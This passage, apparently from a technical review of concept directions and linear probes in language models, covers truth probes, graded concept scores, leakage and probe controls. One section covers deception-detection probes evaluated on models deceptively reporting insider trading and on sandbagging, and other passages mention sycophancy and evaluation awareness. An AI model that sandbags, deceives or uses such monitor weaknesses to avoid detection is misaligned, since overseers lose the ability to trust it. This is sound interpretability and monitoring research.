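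A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrow training data fail to reveal it. The claim about narrow training data is convincing, but "truth" may be the wrong name for the direction. The labels in the pretend-dishonest data are reversed, so the joint probe has to rank true statements above false ones in most datasets and below them in that one.

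A probe that tracked compliance would do this, because a false statement violates a request for a fact and a true one violates a request to pretend. Compliance is less likely to explain the results on agreement with users, so the direction probably doesn't track compliance alone. But probes score higher on this dataset if they use the association that von Klinski and colleagues tried to remove, so their probe would score close to 0 if it worked as intended.

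To separate the general directions from the specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing several directions that the domains shared, they still found directions that were accurate within one domain and near chance elsewhere. Other directions transferred to some domains but not all.

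This shows that directions of varying generality separate the labels, but it is less clear that the narrow ones represent truth. A language model generated most of the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by inserting "not" or "no". Negation therefore predicts falsehood in those datasets, and a direction that worked in only one domain might reflect how the model altered that domain's statements. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such spurious features.

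Their comparison of probes is useful beyond this question. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that takes the spread of the activations into account explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it makes sense that it predicts transfer so well. Two weight vectors can have low cosine similarity because they differ in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and still give almost the same scores. Low cosine similarities between probes, including some in earlier sections, may therefore overstate how differently the probes behave.

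In a steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, by 0.05 in log probability on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions suit monitoring better than control. The effects were larger when the model was initially more confident in the correct answer, as expected from answer mass. They were minimal when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, whereas Yu and colleagues found a reversal in such cases.

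Chat training seems to change these relationships. Probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on agreement with users in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

### Choosing a subspace for deception probes

If a probe mixes general and specific directions, restricting it to the right part of activation space might improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play scenarios with an incentive to deceive, then tested them on reports of insider trading, answers to a direct question about that trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test).

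They first found the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most. A search then added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved the result on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-play data alone. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to come close to a probe trained on the new data:

| Test data | Full activations | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen by the search |
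|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the direct question about insider trading, the full probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The original probe's most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the full activations. Much of what made the probe accurate on role-play was therefore specific to role-play.

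The search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception, which a developer would not have if nobody had seen that kind before. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried a method that uses only the source data. A language model read the role-play responses at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it should generalise. On the insider trading reports, selecting the 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search. On sandbagging, the dataset least like role-play, it closed only 25%.

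## Why graded concept scores differ from category labels

The truth probes in the previous section only had to separate two classes. Politeness comes in degrees, and someone monitoring a chatbot might want a score of how polite each reply is. A high AUROC or accuracy is no evidence that a projection score measures degrees of politeness, since neither metric changes if examples with the same label swap scores.

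### A perfect AUROC with the order reversed

Suppose people rate six requests for politeness from 1 to 6, and a dataset labels the top three polite and the bottom three rude:

| Human rating | Label | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Polite | 7 |
| 5 | Polite | 8 |
| 4 | Polite | 9 |
| 3 | Rude | 1 |
| 2 | Rude | 2 |
| 1 | Rude | 3 |

Every polite request scores higher than every rude one, so the AUROC is 1. But within each label, the more polite a request is, the lower it scores. The most polite request scores lowest of the three polite ones, and the rudest scores highest of the three rude ones.

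The correlation between the scores and the ratings across all six requests would probably mislead someone who saw only that into thinking the direction tracks degrees of politeness reasonably well. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.72, and the Spearman correlation, which is the same calculation on ranks, is 0.54. But a score that only repeated the label (1 for polite, 0 for rude) would have a higher Pearson correlation with the ratings, 0.88.

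The covariance behind the Pearson correlation has one part that comes from differences between the labels and another that comes from differences within them. Writing $s$ for scores, $r$ for ratings and $k$ for the label,

$$\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)=\sum_k n_k(\bar s_k-\bar s)(\bar r_k-\bar r)+\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(s_i-\bar s_k)(r_i-\bar r_k)$$

In the example, the first part is 27 and the second is −4. The gap between polite and rude requests is so large that it hides the reversal.

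Anyone who claims that a direction measures degrees should therefore report the within-class correlation, which is the correlation between scores and ratings among examples that share a label. In the example, it is −1 for both labels. One can also report how much adding the score to the label improves predictions of the ratings, but this can mislead if one ignores the sign of the score's weight in the regression. Here the label alone explains 77% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the score raises this to 100%, but the score's weight is negative because higher scores go with lower ratings within each label.

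### How much correlation the label can produce

For rank correlations, a short formula shows how much the label contributes. Suppose there are many examples without ties, a fraction $p$ of them have ratings above the cut-off and so carry the positive label, and the AUROC is 1. Then

$$\rho = 3p(1-p) + p^3\rho_+ + (1-p)^3\rho_-$$

where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the rank correlations within the two classes. With an even split, the overall correlation is 0.75 if the order within each class is random, and still 0.5 if it is fully reversed. (The 0.54 above is slightly higher because there are only six requests.)

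This helps to interpret the reasoning direction of Hong and colleagues, whose scores had rank correlations of 0.840 and 0.752 with GPT-4o's reasoning scores in two models. The two classes were also defined by splitting GPT-4o's scores at 0.5. If the classes were equally large and the direction separated them perfectly, 0.752 would mean almost no correlation within the classes, and 0.840 would mean an average within-class correlation of 0.36. The real within-class correlations could be a good deal higher, because a direction that separated the classes imperfectly would need higher correlations within them to reach the same total. The overall correlations alone don't show how well the direction separated the classes.

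### Semantic projection

An early attempt to read degrees from a direction used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) drew a line from "small" to "big" in an embedding called GloVe and projected animals' vectors onto it to predict each animal's size. To depend less on word choice, they used three words for each end (small, little, tiny and large, big, huge) and averaged the nine vector differences between the two sets. These differences were only loosely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 between each one and the mean of the rest.

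This line uses no labelled examples, so it can't pick up labelling artefacts. It can still pick up other meanings of the words at its ends. For example, "big" often means "important".

The test covered nine categories, such as animals, sports and cities, and 17 features, such as size, danger and cost. For each combination of category and feature that made sense, 25 people rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. Grand and colleagues dropped four combinations on which the raters barely agreed, leaving 52. The Pearson correlations between the projections and the average ratings ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The median was 0.47, and 25 correlations exceeded 0.5. Without the subtraction, the median was much lower, at 0.18 for projections onto the words for the "more" end alone and 0 for the "less" end alone.

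The 0.94 for first names is less informative than it looks, because most of it probably comes from differences between groups of names. The researchers chose 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex names. If the raters kept these groups apart, a score that ordered the three groups correctly but arranged the names within each group at random would put 83% of all pairs in the right order. Semantic projection put 87% in the right order.

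Across all 52 combinations, projections put a median of 65% of pairs in the same order as the ratings. Grand and colleagues divided this by the raters' consistency with one another, 73%, and reported that the method reached 90% of the upper bound. But guessing would get half the pairs right and so reach 68% of that bound. The projections beat chance by 15 percentage points, which is about 65% of the 23-point gap between chance and the upper bound. This is a respectable result for a method that only subtracts word vectors, but it is clearly not close to the upper bound.

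Grand and colleagues checked whether a few extreme items, such as whales and mice, explained the fit. They took the 31 combinations with significant results and removed the ten most extreme items from each, one at a time. The median correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Agreement among the raters also fell, from 0.80 to 0.66, and the two declines were statistically indistinguishable, so noisier ratings could explain the drop in correlation. This suggests that the fit does not depend on a few extreme items, but the remaining data still include both large and small animals, so the check does not test whether the fit holds within either group.

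### The same ratings in a large language model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used the same 52 combinations to test the language model LLaMA3-70B. The median Spearman correlation was 0.817, and 48 of the 52 exceeded 0.5. The procedure for animals and size was as follows:

1. Show the model two examples in the prompt, one for each extreme of the scale, such as an ant and a whale.
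2. Ask it to rate each animal, and record the activation just before its answer, in the second-to-last layer.
3. Subtract the ant's activation from the whale's to get the scale.
4. Project every animal's activation onto this scale.

The improvement over word embeddings is large, but the two methods didn't have the same information. GloVe's line came from general adjectives and was used for every category, whereas LLaMA's scale came from two members of the category already identified in the prompt as its extremes. The activation also comes from just before the model gives a rating, so the projection may mostly reflect that rating. The result is strong evidence that the model can rank animals by size when asked, but weaker evidence that it has a size direction that would also work on ordinary text.

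It is also uncertain how much of the 0.817 reflects fine distinctions. By the formula above, a score that perfectly divided each category into a larger and a smaller half would reach 0.75 without ordering the items inside each half, and an average correlation of only 0.27 within the halves would raise it to 0.817. If the scores and ratings followed a joint bell curve, a total of 0.817 would imply a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7 within each half. Xu and colleagues found that their advantage over word embeddings remained when they excluded items with extreme values, which makes the second case more likely. Calculating the correlations within each half would show which case is correct.

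### Typicality within a category

In 1975, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had 209 native English speakers rate how good an example each item was of its category, from 1 for the most typical to 7 for the least. They rated robins as better examples of birds than penguins. Both animals have the label "bird", so most of the information in these ratings is missing from the category label.

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) compared 565 of Rosch's typicality ratings, across ten categories, with the probability that language models gave to the category name, such as "bird" after "A robin is a". The models were transformers from before 2021, such as GPT-2 and BERT, and their rank correlations with the ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A baseline that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did worse than all of them but came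 close to several of the smaller ones, so some of the agreement with people may come from memorised phrases.

These figures come from output probabilities, so they don't show what the activations contain. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors inside more than 40 models to test whether they reflect human categories and how typical each item is of its category. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from Rosch's studies and a similar study. To test the categories, they clustered the items' vectors without labels and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. To test typicality, they measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this similarity with the item's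 typicality. Most correlations were below 0.2.

The layers that best separated the categories had weaker correlations with typicality than the input layer did. Researchers often take concept directions from the layer with the highest AUROC. If the same trade-off holds for concept directions, that choice would favour layers with less information about how strongly a concept applies.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress categories and lose the fine distinctions people make. A simpler explanation is that similarity to a category name, such as "bird", is a crude measure of typicality. In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) tried several measures on one model, BERT, and found that the choice made a substantial difference. The best measure separated a word's senses, so that the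 colour "orange" didn't affect the score for the fruit. Shani and colleagues say that words with several senses are rare in their data and can't explain their findings. But Renner and colleagues used WordNet, a large database of word meanings, and counted an average of 4.7 senses for the items in Rosch's ratings. WordNet lists many obscure senses, so the importance of the problem is probably somewhere between these two accounts.

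### Typicality and degree of membership

A low correlation with typicality would not necessarily count against a direction for birds, because an unusual bird such as a penguin is still fully a bird. Psychologists distinguish typicality, or how representative an item is of its category, from graded membership, or how far the item belongs to the category. For example, it is unclear to what extent a bench is a chair.

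Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016), in *HyperLex*, collected ratings that cover both. At least ten people rated each of 2,616 word pairs from 0 to 10 on the question "To what degree is X a type of Y?" The ratings include:

| Pair | Rating |
|---|---|
| ear / head | 0.0 |
| shore / beach | 3.33 |
| to overwhelm / to defeat | 4.75 |
| thesis / statement | 6.17 |
| gate / door | 6.53 |
| chemistry / science | 10.0 |

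Vulić and colleagues deliberately did not separate typicality from membership, to keep the question simple for untrained raters, so the dataset is a poor test of a direction that is supposed to track only one of them. The raters' judgements correlated with one another at about 0.85, which Vulić and colleagues take as a sign that people had little trouble with the task. However, the dataset includes unrelated pairs such as "chimney / swan", which almost everyone will rate near 0. Agreement on those pairs raises the overall figure, just as a label raises a model's correlation, so agreement in the middle of the scale may be lower.

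### Category directions and graded judgements

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found some evidence that a direction computed from category labels can still capture differences of degree. Their sentences described events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday", respectively. For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences and averaged the differences between their activations at the final full stop. In models with at least two billion parameters, the resulting directions classified sentences from other datasets at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did, and often much better.

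Lepori and colleagues then compared the projections with how people distributed their answers across the categories. People disagreed more about sentences whose projections lay between the clusters for two categories. The directions came from experts' category labels, which contained no information about this disagreement.

If most of the sentences are clear cases, though, a model that classified only those correctly would still predict people's answers well overall, so the fit on borderline sentences matters more. Some of the directions were also related to how easily people could picture the event, which would be a confounder for anyone who wanted to measure plausibility alone.

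Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, found a graded effect for groups of sentences. They used 5,000 pairs of sentences that express the same thing in two ways, such as "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her". In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the separation between the activations for the two constructions depended on how strongly people preferred one wording. But two groups can move apart even if the sentences within each aren't in order of preference, so we can't infer that a projection score would rank individual sentences correctly.

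### What a threshold removes

Researchers often turn graded ratings into labels. With a cut-off of 5, "gate / door" in HyperLex gets the same label as "chemistry / science" although their ratings differ by 3.47, while "thesis / statement" and "to overwhelm / to defeat" get opposite labels although their ratings differ by only 1.42. If ratings follow a bell curve, a cut at the median keeps 64% of their variance. The rest comes from differences within each half, which are necessary for testing degrees.

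The politeness data of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues lose more information about degree, because their classification experiments use only the top and bottom quarters of requests by rating. Leaving out the middle half also makes an overall correlation nearly useless for testing whether a score tracks degrees of politeness or only the label. If the ratings are normally distributed, a score that only repeats the label would have a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the remaining ratings.

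The omitted middle half of the requests already has ratings and would make a good test. If a direction computed from the extremes tracks politeness, it should place these requests between the two groups, roughly in order of their ratings. If it detects only some phrase common in the polite quarter, it would more likely divide them by whether they contain that phrase. Annotators seldom agreed about requests in the middle, so even an excellent direction would correlate only modestly with the ratings there.

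### Directions fitted to ratings

One can also use the ratings to compute the direction. In Schwalbe's review, most methods for image networks need two-way labels, but regression concept vectors, which Graziani and colleagues introduced in 2018, use continuous values. The idea is to fit a linear regression that predicts the rating from the activation,

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(r_i - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2$$

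and take $w$ as the concept direction. The difference in means has a graded counterpart too:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,h_i$$

Each activation counts in proportion to how far its rating is from the average. If half the ratings are +1 and half are −1, $v$ is half the difference in means.

A direction fitted to ratings can learn degrees of a concept, but it may not. Regression minimises total error, and in the example with six requests, the label alone explains 77% of the variance. A direction that found only the two classes would therefore have a high $R^2$ (the share of variance explained), so the within-class correlation is still needed to check whether the direction tracks degrees.

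Confounders also enter as before. In the model with a politeness term $c\,u$ and a length term $z\,w$, where $w$ is again the effect of length on the activation, the graded direction is

$$v = \mathrm{Cov}(r,c)\,u + \mathrm{Cov}(r,z)\,w$$

If longer requests get higher ratings, $v$ includes length. Finer ratings remove the rounding but leave this term in place.

### Label leakage through soft scores

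Variation within a class can even carry information about a different label. This happens in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then predict a final label from them. For example, a model might predict "zebra" after predicting "stripes", "black" and "white". This design lets a person inspect and correct the concepts.

Suppose such a model has one concept, politeness, and has to predict whether a request will get an answer. Instead of a yes or no, it passes on a soft score between 0 and 1:

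| | Answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rude | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Rounding these scores gives the right politeness label every time, so the AUROC for politeness is 1. But a flexible enough final classifier can also tell from the exact values whether the request was answered. Training both stages together encourages this encoding because it reduces error on the final label. Someone reading the scores would take the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 for a difference in politeness, when it actually encodes the final label. Researchers call this leakage. Training the final classifier on the true concept labels, separately from the first stage, prevents it from learning to use the extra information.

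Designers of many newer models allow leakage deliberately, because the named concepts rarely contain everything the task needs. They represent each concept with a vector or add a channel that bypasses the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that this raises accuracy on familiar images but causes problems on unfamiliar ones. When they added noise to images and then corrected every concept by hand, a model with concept vectors was still significantly less accurate than on clean images, because the leaked information remained in the vectors. In the original design, the correction replaces each soft score with a fixed value, which removes any leaked information, so accuracy after correction was the same on noisy and clean images.

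Their solution gives each concept a fixed vector plus one that depends on the image. It multiplies the image-dependent vector by $1-H(\hat p)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted concept probability (0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when it is 50/50). Leakage therefore shrinks when the model is unsure, as it tends to be on unfamiliar images. On familiar images the leakage remains by design, so the vectors for those images do not measure the concept alone.

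A researcher who computes a direction in an already trained network doesn't train that network to encode a label in the score. But the basic ambiguity is the same, because a perfect AUROC only requires every positive example to score higher than every negative one. Within each class, the scores can still vary with any other property that the network represents.

### Reasons for a low within-class correlation

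Some concepts, such as primality, have no degrees. The next section covers membership tests on mathematical concepts of this kind. AUROC on well-controlled data is a reasonable measure for them, because there are no differences in degree within a class for the score to match. Systematic variation in the score within a class is a warning sign, as in Klein's example, where length changed the score without affecting its AUROC.

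In other cases the concept has degrees, but the human data hardly show them. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, found this when they checked a measure of stereotypes against the McRae norms, for which 30 people per concept listed its features. They took 12 pairs of opposite features, such as hot and cold, and compared the probabilities that each of nine language models gave to sentences like "The oven is hot" and "The oven is cold". The human values clustered near 0 and 1 while the models' scores were spread out, so the researchers tested only whether the scores recovered the two-way label. All nine models' scores recovered it well.

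We can't infer from the norms that hot and cold are two-valued. The human value for "cold" is essentially the number of people who listed "cold" divided by the number who listed either feature. If 5 people listed "cold" for a cellar and 25 for a freezer, and nobody listed "hot" for either, both would get a value of 1. The calculation discards the difference in counts, and the counts themselves measure how readily people think of a feature rather than temperature. The same concepts could be used to test for degrees if people rated how cold each one is.

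Even with good ratings, we should expect a lower correlation within a class than across the whole dataset. The ratings within a class cover a narrower range, so the same amount of noise matters more. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with an overall correlation of 0.8, the correlation is about 0.63 within the upper half of the ratings and 0.55 within the top quarter.

Unreliable ratings further reduce the within-class correlation. Grand and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each correlation by the agreement between raters. For a within-class correlation, that agreement should also be measured within the class, because agreement across the whole dataset will usually be higher and make the direction look worse than it is. A within-class correlation near 0 provides very little information unless the raters agree well about the order of the examples in that class.

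### Other graded quantities

A positive within-class correlation doesn't prove that a direction tracks the concept either, since other properties also come in degrees. Word frequency is an obvious one for typicality. Renner and colleagues found that a measure based on WordNet matched their best results from BERT, and a closer look at the measure suggests why this should worry us. For an item $e$ and a category $c$ that contains it in WordNet, the measure is

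$$\mathrm{sim}(e,c)=\frac{2\log P(c)}{\log P(e)+\log P(c)}$$

where $P$ is the frequency with which a concept or any of its subtypes occurs in a body of text. Within one category $P(c)$ is constant, so the measure ranks items purely by how common they are. Robins come before ostriches if people write about them more. Frequency alone can thus predict typicality about as well as BERT did. Combining the two predicted it better than either, with a correlation above 0.5, so BERT did contribute something beyond this ranking.

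A graded score might also track the model's confidence or answer mass, which the section on truth described. Suppose a request could be read as friendly or sarcastic. An activation halfway between the polite and rude averages might mean that the model represents the request as neutral, or that it represents both readings. Average human ratings have the same ambiguity. A mean of 50 on a slider could come from ten people who all chose 50, or from five who chose 0 and five who chose 100. A score that tracked only uncertainty could therefore correlate with the averages. Individual ratings would help, because they show which examples people agree are in the middle, and one could test the direction on those.

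The ratings are a dataset too, and have their own artefacts. Grand and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, so the ratings of world cities by cost partly reflect what Americans have heard about those cities. Rosch's ratings are half a century old, and the typical toy has probably changed. People may also rate some birds as more typical because they are familiar. In that case, frequency affects both the ratings and the model's score, and collecting ratings more carefully won't remove the resulting correlation.

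One remedy is to measure such a property and subtract its effect from the score. Misra and colleagues did this in a second experiment, which tested how much the sentence "Robins can dax" raised the probability of "All birds can dax". The probability might rise just because the second sentence repeats "can dax", so they also measured the probability of the same conclusion about an unrelated category, and of the original conclusion after a scrambled version of the first sentence. Together, these two controls explained 43% of the variance in the scores. After Misra and colleagues subtracted the controls' contribution, the scores still corresponded modestly with the typicality ratings.

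## Controls on the data and the readout

Misra and colleagues could subtract the effect of repeated words because they had thought to measure it. Some other controls don't require researchers to identify the confounder in advance. Instead, researchers change the labels, the network, the text or the token where they read the activation. But these controls were designed for different problems, so a direction can pass several and still track an artefact.

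### Random labels

In the simplest control, a researcher shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe on the same activations, and tests it on new examples with their true labels. Accuracy should fall to chance, because nothing about a text predicts a randomly assigned label.

A probe can pass a shuffled-label control by detecting a confounder instead of the concept. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to sort descriptions into ten emotions. The best probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10.6% when the labels were shuffled. But a classifier that saw only word counts reached 54.6%, so the probe may have relied mostly on vocabulary.

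The control is still useful for catching mistakes in the procedure. Suppose a researcher tests 30 layers on 100 examples and reports the best one. If the layers were independent, luck alone would bring the best layer to about 60% on a two-way task. Repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, with shuffled labels shows how much of the reported accuracy comes from that choice.

Random directions serve a similar purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested ten random directions at every layer of six models, and their AUROCs for separating a benchmark from a chat log stayed close to 0.5. The average would be 0.5 for any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn. The narrow spread, however, shows that arbitrary directions don't separate the two datasets. A direction that tracked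 chat format would also beat random ones.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined image classifiers that make their decisions from scores on many concept directions. Replacing the learned directions with the same number of random ones lowered accuracy only slightly, so good accuracy is no evidence that the scores measure the named concepts.

### Control tasks and selectivity

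A flexible probe can succeed by memorising words. For example, it could label parts of speech by learning that "table" is usually a noun, without using anything the network computed about the sentence. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

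$$\text{Selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control task}}$$

They tested it on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
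| ELMo, layer 1 | Same, only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe.

High selectivity doesn't rule out a confounder. Suppose every polite request in a dataset is long and every rude one is short. A probe that uses only length scores 100% on the real labels and 50% on random ones, so its selectivity is 50 points. A probe that uses only politeness gets the same scores. High selectivity therefore indicates only that the activations encode something that predicts the labels, which is weaker than the claim by Barez and colleagues that it indicates the activations genuinely encode the target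 property.

Selectivity isn't a pure measure of memorisation by the probe either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task for every word in the training data. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word it has been given, which varies between networks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially in a network with random weights, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's experiment it was highest in the untrained layers.

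For a difference in means, memorisation is a smaller worry, because the method only computes two averages.

### Untrained networks

Another control repeats the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The trained network should do much better than this copy if training gave it a representation of the concept. But if the direction depends on which words appear, the copy may do nearly as well, because random layers still carry information about the input.

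*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of tests, they found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. In the equivalent experiment for language models, researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe still predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is less surprising than the salmon result, because the average still depends on whether the sentence contained words like "awful" or "wonderful".

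The paper proposes a formal test that repeats the analysis on $B$ random networks and counts how many do at least as well as the trained one. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. A small p-value shows that the trained network does better but not by how much, which also matters. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for interpretable features scored 0.60–0.68 in three untrained models and 0.76–0.84 in the trained versions. That paper attributes the untrained models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input word vectors.

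A trained network may still represent the concept even if probes on it are no more accurate than probes on a random network. Probes on ELMo's second layer were only 0.3 points more accurate than probes on the untrained layers, but their control score was ten points lower. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second-layer probes relied less on word identity and more on properties the network had learned.

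Passing the random-network control does not show that a direction tracks a concept, because many artefacts also appear only in trained networks. For example, a random network has no estimate of how likely an answer is, so a "truth" direction that tracked only likelihood would easily pass.

### Surface baselines

A surface baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe that sees only simple properties of the input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the best baseline's accuracy from the probe's accuracy at its best layer:

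$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{best probe accuracy} - \text{best baseline accuracy}$$

The paper treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe outperforms baselines that use word counts, question length, digits, capital letters and the subject area.

The result depends on how carefully the baseline is built. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested four kinds of text input for its baseline, and sequences of three to five characters did better than whole words. A baseline trained on too little data also makes the probe look better than it is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

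Activations' advantage over word counts varies a lot between concepts. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from words, and attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies models that tell users what they want to hear, the advantage was 0.03–0.08 in one model and 0.01–0.03 in another.

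The sycophancy paper concludes that its probes must capture at least some structure that one can't recover from the text alone. This is too strong, because the network computes its activations from the text. The result shows only that this word-count classifier did not recover the structure.

More importantly, a probe can beat a word-count classifier and still rely on the confounder. Suppose again that all the polite requests come from Wikipedia and all the rude ones from Stack Exchange. Word counts might identify the site 90% of the time, while a probe on the network's activations, which also encode layout and sentence structure, might identify it 99% of the time. The probe would beat the baseline by nine percentage points without tracking politeness.

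Failing to beat the baseline is also ambiguous. Words such as "thanks" and "idiot" carry real information about politeness, so even an excellent direction may add little to a good baseline.

### Regressing out word statistics

Residualisation goes further by removing whatever the word statistics can predict from the projection score. One fits a regression

$$s(x) = a + b\,m(x) + e(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is a score computed from words alone, and tests whether the residual $e(x)$ still separates the labels. If the direction tracks only vocabulary, nothing should remain.

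However, this can remove part of the concept too. Let $c$ be +1 for a polite request and −1 for a rude one, and let $m$ be +1 if the vocabulary sounds polite and −1 if it sounds rude. Suppose half the requests are polite and the two properties agree in 90% of cases. Compare a score that tracks only politeness with one that tracks only vocabulary, both with noise of variance 1:

| Score | AUROC for politeness | After regression on vocabulary |
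|---|---|---|
| $c$ + noise | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| $m$ + noise | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The regression correctly removes everything from the second score, but it also removes most of the first score's advantage over chance, even though that score never used vocabulary. If politeness and vocabulary agreed in 99% of cases, the first score would fall to 0.52. So when a concept is closely tied to certain words, a residual at chance is only weak evidence that the score doesn't track the concept. If the residual is well above chance, the score depends on something beyond the measured word statistics, which could be the concept or another confounder.

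### Mathematical concepts

Directions for mathematical concepts can be checked against exact definitions, which a concept like politeness lacks. For example, it follows from the definitions that every field is a ring and that the integers do not form a field. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used such definitions to test concept vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, including 101 structures (such as rings), 35 techniques (such as induction) and 18 specific objects (such as the integers).

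Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts using each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. Gangloff ran the texts through four other models and recorded the activation at each text's last token. The two main models were versions of Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The vector for a concept was its average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. Gangloff also computed vectors the same way from word statistics, which combined counts of words and word pairs into 512 numbers per text.

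The activation vectors separated texts about a concept from other texts with an average AUROC of 0.72–0.79, while word statistics reached 0.98. The word statistics had an advantage because they cover the whole text, whereas the activation comes from one token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the AUROC to 0.95–0.97, but averaging the input word vectors alone gave 0.90–0.91.

Gangloff also sorted the texts into 20 groups by the scores that word statistics gave them, and compared texts only within each group. The activations still separated concepts, at 0.59–0.64. But word statistics reached 0.86 within the same groups, so the grouping did not hold vocabulary constant.

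#### The inclusion graph

The main test used a graph in which an arrow from one structure to another means that every instance of the first is an instance of the second. There is a path from "field" to "ring", for example, so "ring" is an ancestor of "field". For two concepts $c$ and $c'$, Gangloff measured how highly the texts about $c$ score on the vector for $c'$, compared with the texts about $c'$ itself:

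$$r(c\to c') = \frac{\text{average score of texts about } c \text{ on } v_{c'}}{\text{average score of texts about } c' \text{ on } v_{c'}}$$

The ratio fell with distance in the graph. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.26 for those five steps away. Concept vectors therefore reflect how close two concepts are. Ratios computed from word statistics fell in the same way, and after Gangloff regressed the models' ratios on them, the residuals no longer fell with distance.

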